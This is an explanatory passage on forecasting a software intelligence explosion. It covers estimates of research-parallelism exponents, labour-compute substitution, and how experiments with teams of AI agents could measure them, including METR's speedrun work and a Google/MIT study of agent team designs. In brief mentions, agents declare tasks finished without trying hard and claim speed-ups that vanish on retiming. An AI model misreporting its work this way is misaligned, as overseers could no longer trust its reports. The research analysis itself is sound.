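Contributors may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, which would make the estimate overstate the effect of testing, because some of the progress came from the ideas. If they test more when they are stuck, the estimate understates the effect. The usual remedy is to find a variable that affects progress only by changing the number of tests. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable but found no suitable one.

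The chess data also show that a shortcut for estimating r can be far off. Dividing the growth of efficiency (55% a year) by the growth of testing (23%) gives 2.4, almost three times the full model's estimate of 0.83. The shortcut is valid only once growth has settled down, and with these exponents the influence of the starting point halves only about every eight years, which is most of the Stockfish record. Several of the values of r used in forecasts of a software explosion come from the same shortcut. It is probably safer for AI companies, because their research input grows much faster. At threefold growth a year and λ = 0.6, the starting point's influence halves in about a year.

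### The published returns, and what counts as a researcher

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues' only usable measure of progress was an average doubling time. They combined it with the growth in the number of authors publishing on the subject and a deliberately vague starting guess, under which λ has a median of 1 and a 90% range of 0.08 to 12.7. The table shows these results and the two cases above, with 90% ranges in brackets. The ranges in the first two rows are calculated from the standard errors, and the US value of r assumes that λ is positive.

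| Field | Measure of research input | λ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | research spending divided by wages | 1.33 (−0.02 to 2.7) | 0.25 (0.16 to 0.34) |
| Computer chess | tests per day | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.52) | 0.83 (0.58 to 1.07) |
| Computer vision | authors of papers | 1.41 (0.29 to 6.0) | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | authors of papers | 1.48 (0.27 to 6.7) | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.7) |
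| Logic solvers | authors of papers | 2.14 (0.39 to 11.3) | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming | authors of papers | 1.26 (0.22 to 5.8) | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.1) |

The last four values of λ are above 1, but they depend heavily on the starting guess, and their ranges all include both *GATE*'s 0.4 and the 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use. The estimates are more informative about r, although only the range for logic solvers lies entirely above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) relies on the computer vision figure but cautions that this figure measures the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run one. Tadepalli lists 1.26 for the same field, so two published central values differ by 14%, twice the margin by which his efficiency returns exceed the threshold.

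Most of these figures also depend on who counts as a researcher. A count of people who publish on language models leaves out people in other fields whose ideas ended up in those models. Residual connections, which let a signal skip past layers of a neural network, came from computer vision and are now in nearly every language model. Erdil and colleagues point out that counting only the specialists in a young field also gives a lower r than a broad count would. The number of specialists starts small and grows quickly, so the same progress appears to have needed more growth in research.

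Research spending is no better as a measure of research input. The US series divides investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with four or more years of college, so its number of "researchers" is spending divided by a wage rather than a headcount. Bloom and colleagues knew that research input is hard to measure. They considered many more cases than they published, and dropped the price of light because they could not tell which research had contributed to it.

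Counting only researchers also leaves out the compute they use. Suppose λ is really 0.6, labour and compute matter equally, and the compute available for experiments grows three times as fast as the number of authors in percentage terms. An estimate based only on the number of authors would then give an exponent of 1.2. Authors would appear to make each other more productive, when the increase in output per author actually came from more compute. An agent experiment that gave larger teams more compute but counted only the agents would have the same flaw.

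### Four companies and two answers about compute

Whitfill and Wu made two estimates of how easily labour replaces compute at four AI companies, 2.58 and −0.10, which are too far apart to be explained by chance. Even with their more cautious standard errors, the 95% range for the first is about 1.3 to 3.9, and the range for the second goes no higher than about 0.7. The ranges lie on opposite sides of 1, the value that separates replaceable from irreplaceable compute.

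Both results are inferred from how companies respond to prices. A company minimizing the cost of a given amount of research will use more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, and the elasticity measures how strongly it responds. From 2014 to 2024, the price of compute fell steeply relative to salaries, and compute per employee rose by proportionally more, which gives the high value. The second version assumes that researchers need experiments near the size of the company's largest model. Those models grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, so the shift in spending suggests that companies can't replace experiments with people.

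The inputs are rough. The staff numbers come from PitchBook, a commercial database, and mix researchers with operations and product staff. The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute especially weakens the second version, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu admit that this estimate could be badly wrong.

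Their paper includes λ in its model but gives no value for it, and the method could not have produced one. The cheapest mix of people and compute for a given amount of research does not depend on the exponent applied to that research afterwards, so λ drops out of the equation they estimate. It also drops out of their condition for an explosion when labour cannot replace compute. In that case, software accelerates without limit only if new ideas become easier to find as software improves, which they think is fairly implausible.

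Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, use patent applications from 1968 to 2019 to estimate an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 between research workers and research capital in American research as a whole. The less optimistic of the two company estimates is also below 1, but much further from it. If the elasticity at AI companies were 0.75, and labour and compute were equally important, ten times the researchers on the same compute would multiply research input by 2.5, and no number of researchers could raise it more than eightfold.

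### Why copies might suffer a smaller penalty

Forethought estimates r from human research and then treats full automation as a special case in which AI systems do the same work. That is reasonable if a thousand copies of a model divide up research about as well as a thousand people do. Copies and people differ in many ways, but a difference affects λ only if its proportional effect on output changes with team size. For example, copies that were half as productive as people at every team size would have the same λ.

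Differences in talent are the clearest reason to expect a smaller parallelism penalty for AI copies than for human researchers. When a field doubles in size, it usually takes in people who would not have got a job there before, so headcount overstates the growth in research labour. Erdil and colleagues cite work by Lukas Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that even adjusting for wages may not correct for this. If doubling headcount adds only 70% to the ability-weighted workforce, a measured exponent of 0.6 implies an exponent of 0.78 for people of equal ability. Copies of a model are equally able, so the higher figure would be the right starting point for them. To test this, an experimenter could enlarge one team with identical agents and another with agents running on progressively weaker models. The exponent should be clearly higher for the identical agents, and the gap would indicate how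 much of the human penalty comes from declining talent.

Agents can also give each other their complete working records, whereas a human colleague might get a half-hour meeting and a slide deck. That should reduce duplication, but it becomes expensive as the team grows. If each agent writes half a million tokens a day and reads everything the others wrote, ten agents write 5 million tokens and read 45 million, while a hundred agents write 50 million and read about 5 billion. Reading a token costs less than writing one, but total reading grows with the square of team size, as meetings do in Brooks's argument, so agents in a large enough team would have to rely on summaries. An experiment would support a higher λ only if it charged teams for the tokens they read and still found that sharing helps a team of a hundred at least as much, proportionally, as it helps a team of ten.

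Some human duplication is deliberate. Jones and Williams distinguish accidental duplication, such as two researchers discovering the same improvement in inkjet printing, from companies racing each other to a patent. Copies working for one company have no careers to advance and no patents to race each other for. But human researchers within a company also share an employer, so this advantage matters mainly when the human exponent comes from a whole field or economy. Rival AI companies will also keep racing each other, each with its own copies. Agents might also behave like rivals if their training or instructions reward individual results. Researchers could test this by giving some teams a shared score and others a score for each agent, then counting how often two agents knowingly work on the same thing. If rivalry explains part of the human penalty, teams with a shared score should duplicate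 less work, and the difference should grow with team size.

New human researchers slow a team down at first because experienced colleagues have to stop and teach them, whereas an AI agent can read the project's files and start within minutes. Research staff at AI companies grow about 2.4-fold a year, on Tadepalli's estimate, so at any moment roughly 58% of them have been there less than a year, even if nobody leaves. This need not have affected the historical exponent, because under steady growth the share of newcomers stays the same and lowers productivity by the same proportion every year. Onboarding becomes important when a workforce expands suddenly, as most forecasters expect it to when AI researchers arrive. An experimenter could test whether onboarding is instant for agents by adding ninety of them to a team of ten halfway through a run and comparing it with a team that had a hundred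 all along. If it is, the two teams should soon progress at the same pace, after allowing for the work the smaller team had not yet done.

### Why copies might suffer a larger one

People with different educations notice different things, but copies of a model have the same training and tend to miss the same ideas, so they may propose the same experiments. When a hundred researchers choose blindly among a hundred ideas and cover 63 of them, as in the earlier example, 1% more researchers will cover 0.58% more ideas. If copies can think of only fifty of those ideas, a hundred copies will cover 43, and 1% more copies will cover 0.31% more. In teams of ten, the increases are 0.95% for researchers and 0.90% for copies. Missing the same ideas therefore reduces the gain from adding copies much more in large teams, and an experimenter who stops at ten agents could easily overlook the effect.

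*Prompting Diverse Ideas*, a 2024 paper on AI-generated product ideas, estimates how many ideas a model has available by adapting a method for counting fish in a pond. Ecologists mark the fish they catch, throw them back and see how many marked fish turn up again. The paper counts a new idea as a repeat if its similarity score with any earlier idea is at least 0.8. Suppose a thousand agents made a thousand proposals, of which 300 were distinct. If all ideas were equally likely, the pool would hold about 310, and ten thousand more agents would find perhaps a dozen new ones. An experiment using this method would have to compare copies of one model with a mixed group, either people or several different models, on the same problem. A much smaller pool for the copies would support a lower λ for them.

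Human researchers who have spent two years on a project remember what failed and often why. An agent starting a new session remembers only what is in its notes. This handicaps a single agent too, so it lowers the exponent only if it gets worse in bigger teams, which there is reason to expect. Suppose each agent produces half a million tokens of work a day and can keep a million in view. In a team of two, an agent can follow everything that happened yesterday, but in a team of 200 it can follow only 1% and depends on summaries for the rest. Good shared notes may solve the problem. An experiment could test this by running the same team sizes for an afternoon and for several weeks. If the exponent is much lower in the long runs, even after correcting for the easy ideas running out, memory is probably a cause.

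Compute for experiments is scarcer for copies than it was for people. During the period covered by the human estimates for AI, large companies' computing power grew quickly alongside their staff. A company that starts running a million AI researchers doesn't get a matching increase in chips, and it has to use some of its existing chips to run the copies. As with people, fixed compute lowers the exponent on labour alone but doesn't change λ, so an experimenter has to vary agents and compute separately. If ten times the agents on the same compute make progress twice as fast, and ten times the agents with ten times the compute make progress four times as fast, then λ is 0.6 and the labour share is 0.5.

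Finally, nobody has data on human teams near the size forecasters have in mind. According to Forethought, the compute that trains a frontier model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years many millions. Forethought adds that early systems might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. At that speed, ten million copies would do only as much cognitive work as a few thousand people, but would be much harder to coordinate.

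Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million researchers is about 4,000 times the staff of a company with 5,000. That increase would speed up research 145 times at λ = 0.6 and about 28 times at λ = 0.4. Under Amdahl's law, if 5% of the work had to be done in sequence, the speedup would be less than half a percent. The US series behind the economic estimates covers a thirtyfold increase over two generations. No experiment will soon run 20 million agents on one problem either, but experiments can measure the local exponent at 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. A steady exponent over that range would make the extrapolation somewhat more credible. If it has already fallen at 1,000, the human estimate of λ is probably too high for a million agents.

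## How to turn runs with different numbers of agents into an exponent

To get an exponent from teams of agents, an experimenter picks a research result, such as a 20% cut in the time it takes to train a certain model, and records how long teams of different sizes take to reach it. If N₁ agents take T₁ hours and N₂ agents take T₂ hours, then

local exponent = ln(T₁/T₂) / ln(N₂/N₁)

The exponent is the logarithm of the speed-up divided by the logarithm of the ratio of team sizes. It is 1 if a team twice as large finishes in half the time, and 0 if the larger team finishes no sooner.

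Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent finishes a task in 40 hours, 16 agents finish it in 10 and 64 agents finish it in 8. From 1 to 16 agents, the team becomes four times as fast, so the exponent is ln 4 / ln 16 = 0.50. From 16 to 64, it becomes only 1.25 times as fast, so the exponent is ln 1.25 / ln 4 = 0.16. Running only the smallest and largest teams would give 0.39 and would not show that the last 48 agents saved only two hours. Extending the 0.50 to 64 agents would predict a finish in 5 hours instead of 8.

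The result has to be the same for every team because of the problem Trammell identified, that a larger team uses up the easy improvements sooner. Setting research input equal to N in the law of motion, the time needed to raise software from S₀ to S₁ is

T = (S₁^β − S₀^β) / (aβN^λ)

Idea difficulty multiplies every team's time by the same factor, so it drops out of T₁/T₂, leaving only λ. It still affects the result if all teams work for the same period and the experimenter compares how far they got. If λ is 0.6, β is 0.25 and one agent doubles an algorithm's efficiency in the time allowed, ten agents would achieve 3.2 doublings, for an apparent exponent of 0.51. With β at 2, they would achieve only 1.8 doublings, and the apparent exponent would be 0.27.

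The estimate also needs many repeated runs. If finishing times vary by 30% from run to run and each team size gets five runs, the 95% range for the exponent between 16 and 64 agents is about −0.1 to 0.4. Widely spaced team sizes give more precision, because the same error is divided by the logarithm of a larger ratio, but they average over a range in which the exponent may be changing. A standard error of 0.03 between 1 and 16 agents would require about 26 runs at each size. At $10,000 a run, the amount METR recently allowed a single agent for one research task, those runs would cost about half a million dollars, even if a team costs no more than one agent.

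Some runs will never reach the result, and small teams probably fail more often than large ones. If an experimenter leaves out the failed runs, the remaining small-team runs will tend to be the lucky ones, so small teams will look faster than they are and the estimated exponent will be too low.

### Sequential steps and lucky attempts

Amdahl's law, with s as the share of the work that must be done in sequence, makes N agents

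N / (1 + s(N − 1))

times as fast as one. The local exponent is then

(1 − s) / (1 + s(N − 1))

The local exponent starts at 1 − s, where s is the sequential share of the work. If s is above zero, the exponent falls towards zero as agents are added. In the invented example, a sequential share of 20% gives exactly the fourfold speed-up at 16 agents and predicts 8.5 hours for 64 agents, close to the 8 observed. The local exponent falls from 0.8 with one agent to 0.2 with 16 and 0.06 with 64. The 0.50 measured between 1 and 16 agents is an average over that range, so it is much too high for a team that already has 16.

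The same timings can come from agents who do not cooperate at all. Computer scientists have studied this with Las Vegas algorithms, which always return a correct answer but take an unpredictable amount of time. One can run N copies with different random choices and stop when the first one finishes. *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms* (2012) derives the speed-up from the distribution of run times for a single copy. If a copy is equally likely to finish in the next hour however long it has been running, N copies are N times as fast, and the exponent is 1. But if every copy needs some minimum time before it can finish, the speed-up has a limit.

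Suppose each agent needs at least 8 hours to read the code and train a model once, and then 32 more hours on average before it has a lucky idea. One agent takes 40 hours on average. The fastest of 16 takes 8 + 32/16 = 10 hours on average, and the fastest of 64 takes 8.5. Amdahl's law with s = 0.2 gives the same times, because the two formulas are algebraically identical. An experimenter therefore can't tell from timings alone whether a fifth of the research must be done in order or each attempt takes at least 8 hours.

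The method does provide a baseline for comparison using only single-agent runs. *Using Sequential Runtime Distributions for the Parallel Speedup Prediction* (2024) applies it to programs that search at random for solutions to logic problems, predicting the parallel speed-up from the run times of the non-parallel program. An experimenter could do the same with agents by running a single agent a hundred times and calculating how soon the fastest of 16 such runs would finish. If a real team of 16 that talks and divides the work finishes no sooner, cooperation has not made it faster than 16 agents working independently.

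### A square root in the size of the task

*The Novelty Bottleneck* derives a limit on how quickly a team can finish a task when its members have to keep in touch. It models people who each direct AI agents. With b and g in place of two of its Greek letters, to avoid confusion with idea difficulty, the time a team of n people takes is

T(n) = cE/n + bn + gnτ

E is the size of the task, counted in decisions, and c is the human effort each decision needs. Each person spends time b keeping in touch with each colleague and time gτ integrating what that colleague's agents produce, where τ is how many times faster the agents make each person. The first term shrinks as the team grows and the other two increase. The best team size and the shortest possible time are

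n* = √(cE / (b + gτ))

T* = 2√(cE(b + gτ))

If a task is four times as large, a team twice as large therefore takes twice as long to finish it. With the paper's illustrative values and a task of 5,000 decisions, the best team without AI has 100 people. With agents that speed everyone up tenfold, the best team has 18, because each person produces much more work for colleagues to integrate. The time falls only from 100 units to 55.

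The square root in this result applies to the size of the task, not the size of the team, so it doesn't imply that λ = 0.5. For a fixed task, the equation gives a local exponent of (n*² − n²)/(n*² + n²), where n* is the best team size. This exponent is close to 1 for a small team, 0.6 at half the best size, zero at the best size and negative above it. If the task grows along with the team, each person spends half their time on coordination and decisions per hour rise in proportion to the number of people, so the exponent is 1.

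The paper states five assumptions: decisions are independent, a constant share of them are novel and need a human, checking takes time in proportion to the amount of output, the human knows in advance what they want, and agents do not learn during the task. Together these make total human effort proportional to E. The square root also depends on two features of the equation: the effort divides perfectly among the people, and everyone deals with everyone else. If managers relayed messages so well that overhead grew only with the logarithm of team size, the shortest possible time would grow with the logarithm of E. The paper also argues that new insights have to come in sequence, but the equation has no term for this. Adding one would set a minimum time for a team of any size.

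*The Novelty Bottleneck* calculates all its figures from chosen values. It also excludes AI systems that set their own goals, so applying the equation to autonomous agents would require measuring the overhead for agents instead of people.

### When compute is the limit

Unless labour and compute combine as a simple product, fixed compute also makes the exponent decline, but more slowly. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers raises the pace only about 30-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 0.83 instead of 1. With that elasticity and equal weights on labour and compute, ten times as many researchers raise the pace 2.8-fold, and a thousand times as many raise it 10-fold.

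This decline is hard to detect in small experiments. The exponent would be near 0.4 for a team of ten and near 0.3 for a team of a hundred, a difference smaller than the error from five runs at each size.

### The best score out of N

Many experimenters find it easier to give all teams the same amount of time and keep each team's best result. If the agents work independently, the team's score is the highest of N draws from the distribution of quality for a single attempt. For a bell-shaped distribution, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. The gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of N, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

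A Pareto distribution has a much heavier tail. The chance that an attempt is better than x falls as 1/x^k, so with k = 2.5, an attempt twice as good is 5.7 times as rare. For a large team, the best of N attempts grows in proportion to N^(1/k). With k = 2.5 the exponent is 0.4, so ten times the agents produce a best attempt 2.5 times as good, whether the team started with a hundred agents or ten thousand. An exponent of 0.6 requires k = 1.67.

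Economists know this result from growth theory. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, modelled researchers as sampling new production techniques at random, where the best techniques found so far form the technological frontier. *Production Functions and Technical Change* summarises his finding that exponential growth is possible in such a model only if ideas come from a distribution that is Pareto, at least in the upper tail.

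However, the exponent in the best-of-N score, 1/k, is λ/β, or r, rather than λ. *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on Kortum's model, describes n researchers who each make discoveries at a constant rate, where only discoveries better than the current technology count as improvements. The rate of improvements is proportional to n and falls by a factor of 2^k each time the technology's quality doubles. In the law of motion, λ is therefore 1 and β is k, so λ/β is 1/k.

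An experimenter who scores independent agents after a fixed time may get an exponent of 0.4 even if there is no parallelism penalty. If the experimenter instead measured how long the same agents took to reach a fixed, difficult result, ten times as many agents would reach it ten times as fast, as long as each attempt is short compared with the whole search. The shape of the tail of the score distribution would not matter, because each attempt has some small chance of producing the result and more agents make more attempts per hour.

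The tail may also matter less if agents build new ideas by combining old ones. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) showed that draws from ordinary thin-tailed distributions can sustain exponential growth if the number of draws grows combinatorially. If agents can include or leave out each of twenty techniques, there are about a million combinations, and with thirty techniques there are about a billion. Agents would still have to test the combinations, so this helps only if they can reject most of them using little compute.

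The table gives the exponent an experimenter would measure between successive team sizes. The bell-shaped row assumes that the average attempt improves on the baseline by 2% with a standard deviation of 1%.

| What limits the team | 1 to 10 agents | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant λ of 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20% of the work in sequence | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Everyone keeps in touch with everyone, best size 100 | 1.00 | 0.70 | −0.70 |
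| Fixed compute, elasticity of 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Best score of N attempts, bell-shaped quality | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Best score of N attempts, Pareto tail with k = 2.5 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Between 1 and 10 agents, three of the six rows lie within 0.16 of one another and would be hard to tell apart. By 1,000 agents, their predictions range from no further gain to a fourfold gain for each tenfold increase in agents. A constant exponent below 1 is therefore a substantive assumption about how research works. Among the mechanisms here, only the Pareto tail and the special case in which labour and compute combine as a simple product produce one, and the Pareto tail does so only when the experimenter measures the best score. Cunningham and colleagues instead write Jones's model with elasticities that can change as research inputs and technology change.

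### What a valid experiment must get right

The closest precedent for such an experiment is METR (2026), which compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality on eight GPUs in as little time as possible. METR varied how much money a single agent could spend, not how many agents worked at once, so it did not estimate λ. But it faced most of the problems that would arise in an experiment with teams of agents.

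Scores alone can be used to estimate λ only if ten agents do ten times as much work as one. To compare team designs fairly, an experimenter may instead give every team the same total number of tokens, so that each of ten agents gets a tenth. If the ten agents then match the single agent's score, they probably finished in about a tenth of the time, in which case the exponent was close to 1. Estimating λ from such a study requires the finishing times, because the scores alone give an estimate that is too low, in this case zero.

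The output measure has to track progress and leave room for improvement. If a single agent already scores 80% on a benchmark, no team can score more than 1.25 times as high, so the measured exponent from 1 to 10 agents can't exceed 0.10. METR recommends problems with a continuous score, fairly regular progress and results that are easy to verify. Training time in the speedrun meets these criteria reasonably well. It fell from about 45 minutes to under 2 between May 2024 and April 2026, and contributors were still finding improvements.

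A continuous score biases the exponent in the other direction. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries enough variants will find one that looks faster by chance. If no variant is a real improvement, the best of 100 looks 2.5 standard deviations better than the baseline, and the best of 10,000 looks 3.9 better. A larger team tries more variants, so it appears to make more progress or reach a target sooner, which makes the estimated exponent too high. METR's runs with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress until METR timed their final programs again and found no gain over the baseline. METR did more than 40 reruns of every solution with a claimed improvement.

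The estimate also depends on which record the agents start from. From the March 2026 record, when training took 86 seconds, a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent made real gains of only about 1.5% in five days, and a single GPT-5.5 agent made about 1%. Gains that small would be difficult to use as a target for teams. An older, slower record leaves more room for improvement, but when METR started from the five-minute record, it found contamination from the models' training data. An agent that remembers the answer reaches the target quickly by itself, so adding agents saves no time and the estimated exponent is too low.

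Experimental compute must either stay fixed or change independently of the number of agents, because with Davidson and Houlden's values the exponent falls from 0.6 to 0.3 if compute doesn't grow with the team. If an experimenter adds GPUs with each agent and reports the result as the return to labour, it will overstate what a company could gain from running more copies on the chips it has. Reporting a fixed-compute result as λ will understate λ. The difference is likely to matter a lot for agents like METR's, because experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Each agent had 32 GPUs, so 64 agents sharing 32 GPUs would have half a GPU each. The human contributors METR interviewed used far less compute, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

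Each team size also needs the best organisation for that size. A group chat that suits five agents will probably overload a hundred with messages, and keeping it will make the measured exponent too low at large sizes. A large team can always leave some members idle, so a negative exponent usually means that the organisation was wrong for the size. Improving the team's setup but neglecting the single agent's makes the exponent too high. METR found that agents often declare a task finished when they haven't tried very hard, and it built its system to push them to continue. If the lone agent in the invented example could have finished in 30 hours with better instructions, the exponent from 1 to 16 agents would be 0.40, not 0.50. An experimenter who tries many organisations and reports the fastest should also time it again on fresh runs, since its first result was probably lucky.

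A forecaster who wants the ratio of the AI exponent to the human one needs people to do the same task. METR approximated this by interviewing two prolific contributors and having a language model estimate the effort behind each record. It concluded that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1% improvement. The figure is very uncertain, and METR's main result depends heavily on it. If human labour costs $1,000 per 1% improvement, Claude Opus 4.8 is the better investment for budgets up to $120. If it costs $10,000, that limit rises to $14,400.

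The exponent is less sensitive to errors in the estimates of human hours, because the slope on logarithmic axes stays the same if they are all wrong by the same factor. But METR measured the return to total hours of work and assumed that progress at any moment is proportional to effort, which sets λ to 1. Estimating the human exponent would require comparing periods or teams with different numbers of people working at once. The number of people alone would not be enough, because ten of the contest's 38 contributors produced 90% of the total speed-up. Without such a comparison, a forecaster has to borrow a human exponent from another field, where estimates run from about 0.1 to above 1, so the ratio could be several times too high or too low.

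### Experiments that researchers have proposed

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that researchers would now learn more about a software explosion from new experiments than from further analysis of existing data. They suggested randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers to measure how much less those with smaller budgets discover. They also wanted to measure how much software progress comes from better data, and to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

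None of these experiments varies the number of researchers, so they would help to estimate the labour share but not λ. That would still be valuable, because Ho and Whitfill put the weight on compute at about two thirds. If they are right, the returns to labour alone are about a third of the returns to total research input, which brings all their estimates of r below 1. They doubt that experiments will settle the question, partly because few organisations can afford to test an algorithm at the scale of the largest models.

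Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. The results would show how the logarithm of the time to a result changes with the logarithm of each input. If labour and compute combine as a simple product, the two slopes are −λα and −λ(1 − α), which sum to −λ. If the slope for labour flattens as teams grow, the exponent isn't constant. Random assignment also avoids a problem in the historical data, where companies may have hired more people when research looked promising.

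They consider this experiment expensive and suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour instead of human labour. They want to learn how easily labour can replace compute. If the agents stand in for people, the result is useful only to the extent that the two behave alike. But in a forecast of what happens after AI takes over research, the agents do the labour, so the experiment would measure their exponent directly.

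The cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how many times as much progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute and with twice both. Suppose they answer 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 (invented numbers). The answer for doubling both gives λ = ln 1.5 / ln 2, or 0.58, and the answer for doubling researchers gives an exponent of 0.26 on labour alone. If labour and compute combined as a product, doubling both would give 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56, close to the managers' 1.5. If they had answered 1.1, 1.1 and 1.5, doubling both would give much more than the 1.21 implied by the separate gains, and the company would need people and compute together.

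The survey would give the exponent for human staff at a company's present size, which experiments on agents alone can't. But AI companies have been expanding staff and compute together, so managers have little experience of doubling one without the other.

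## A controlled comparison of agent team designs across six benchmarks

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave the same tasks to single agents and to small teams, with identical prompts and tools. They wanted to know which way of organising agents suits which kind of task, and were not trying to measure λ. Most of their teams had three workers, and they intended a whole team to use no more computing than a single agent. The first version, from December 2025, covered four benchmarks, and the expanded April 2026 version covers six.

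### Five designs and nine models

The single agent works through a task in one loop of reasoning and tool use, with at most ten steps, and keeps a record of everything it has done. In the independent design, three agents work without communicating, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote. In the centralised design, an orchestrator agent splits up the task, assigns the parts to three workers and checks what they return, for up to five rounds. In the decentralised design, three agents with no leader debate for three rounds to reach a consensus. The hybrid design has an orchestrator but also lets the workers message each other.

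The researchers ran every design with nine models from 2025: three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5, three of Google's Gemini models and three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Nine models, five designs and four benchmarks make 180 configurations. The researchers added the last two benchmarks after Anthropic had withdrawn the oldest Claude model, so these used eight models and contributed another 80 configurations. The table shows how the teams did on each benchmark, averaged over the models. Percentages in brackets are changes relative to the single agent.

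| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 50 | 34.9% | centralised, 63.1% (+81%) | independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (facts scattered over many websites) | 100 | 31.8% | decentralised, 34.7% (+9%) | independent (−35%) |
| Workbench (office work such as email and calendars) | 100 | 62.9% | decentralised, 66.4% (+6%) | independent (−11%) |
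| PlanCraft (crafting objects in the game Minecraft) | 100 | 56.8% | hybrid, 34.6% (−39%) | independent, 17.0% (−70%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 20 | 52.2% | hybrid, 51.1% (−2%) | independent, 44.4% (−15%) |
| Terminal-Bench (jobs on a computer's command line) | 20 | 34.4% | independent, 35.0% (+2%) | centralised, 27.8% (−19%) |

The researchers read the agents' logs to find out why teams did well on Finance Agent and badly on PlanCraft. In PlanCraft, a single agent crafting a diorite wall looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team sent one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and left the crafting to a third. On a finance question about a merger, one worker could read regulatory news while a second searched the company's filings and a third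 assessed the effect on its operations. A single agent went through the same sources one after another and covered them in less depth.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results. They also gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1, meant to measure how much each step depends on the one before. Finance Agent scored 0.407 and PlanCraft 0.419, so the score could not have predicted that teams would nearly double the result on Finance Agent and halve it on PlanCraft. The score is also unsuitable for prediction because it is partly calculated from how badly teams did on the benchmark. Determining whether AI research is more like Finance Agent or PlanCraft would require a measure of divisibility that doesn't depend on having run the teams.

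Averaged over every team design and benchmark, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. But a company can use a single agent wherever teams do worse. Picking the best of the five designs for each benchmark would raise the average score from 45.5% to 51.4%, a gain of 13%, though some of the winning designs probably won by chance.

### Whether the teams did the same amount of work

Kim and colleagues state that all designs had the same budget of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per attempt on average. They also say they matched the total number of steps, so that each member of a team took fewer steps than a single agent did. If that is right, the study compares ways of organising the same amount of labour and does not measure the effect of adding labour.

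Other figures in the paper suggest that the teams used more tokens than a single agent. The appendix lists limits of 10 steps for a single agent, 27 for a decentralised team and 45 for the workers in a centralised team. The researchers also report each design's successes per 1,000 tokens, which we can use to calculate its token use relative to a single agent. The next table shows these results and the reported averages for each design. The success rates appear to cover only the four original benchmarks.

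| Design | Success rate | Turns per task | Tokens, relative to single agent | Error amplification in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 1.3 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 2.9 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 4.8 | 5.1 |

Perhaps the 4,800 tokens leave out those that agents use to read each other's messages. The paper does not reconcile the two sets of figures, and the implied exponent depends heavily on which set one uses. A decentralised team scored about the same as a single agent. If it used the same number of tokens and its three members worked side by side, it finished in about a third of the time, which gives an exponent close to 1. If its 26.1 turns were split evenly among three agents, each took 8.7 turns, and the team needed about 20% longer than the single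 agent's 7.2, which gives an exponent of about −0.2. Finishing times would settle this, but the paper reports scores and turn counts instead.

The benchmark scores cannot substitute for a measure of the pace of progress. Treating the ratio of the centralised to the single-agent score on Finance Agent as a speed-up gives a local exponent of 0.54 for three workers, which is close to 0.6 only by coincidence. The same calculation for PlanCraft gives −0.64.

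A separate study from Stanford, covered in The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, compared a single agent with five team designs on two reasoning benchmarks. With equal compute, the single agent nearly always did at least as well as the teams, and the researchers concluded that the apparent advantage of teams comes largely from using more compute. This gives a customer with a fixed budget good reason to avoid teams, but estimating λ means measuring the effect of the extra compute.

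### How mistakes spread

The result the researchers publicised most is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold, while centralised teams, which have an orchestrator, amplify them 4.4-fold. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a post on Google's research blog, describe this as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The paper instead defines it as the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in the agents' logs. Failure rates differ much less. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. For centralised teams, the ratio is 1.01.

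An orchestrator seems to catch certain mistakes. Single agents forgot or ignored something they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases and independent teams in 24%, compared with 8% for teams with an orchestrator. But agents in the hybrid design, which has the most complicated rules, misread each other or got in each other's way in 12% of cases, against 2% for centralised teams.

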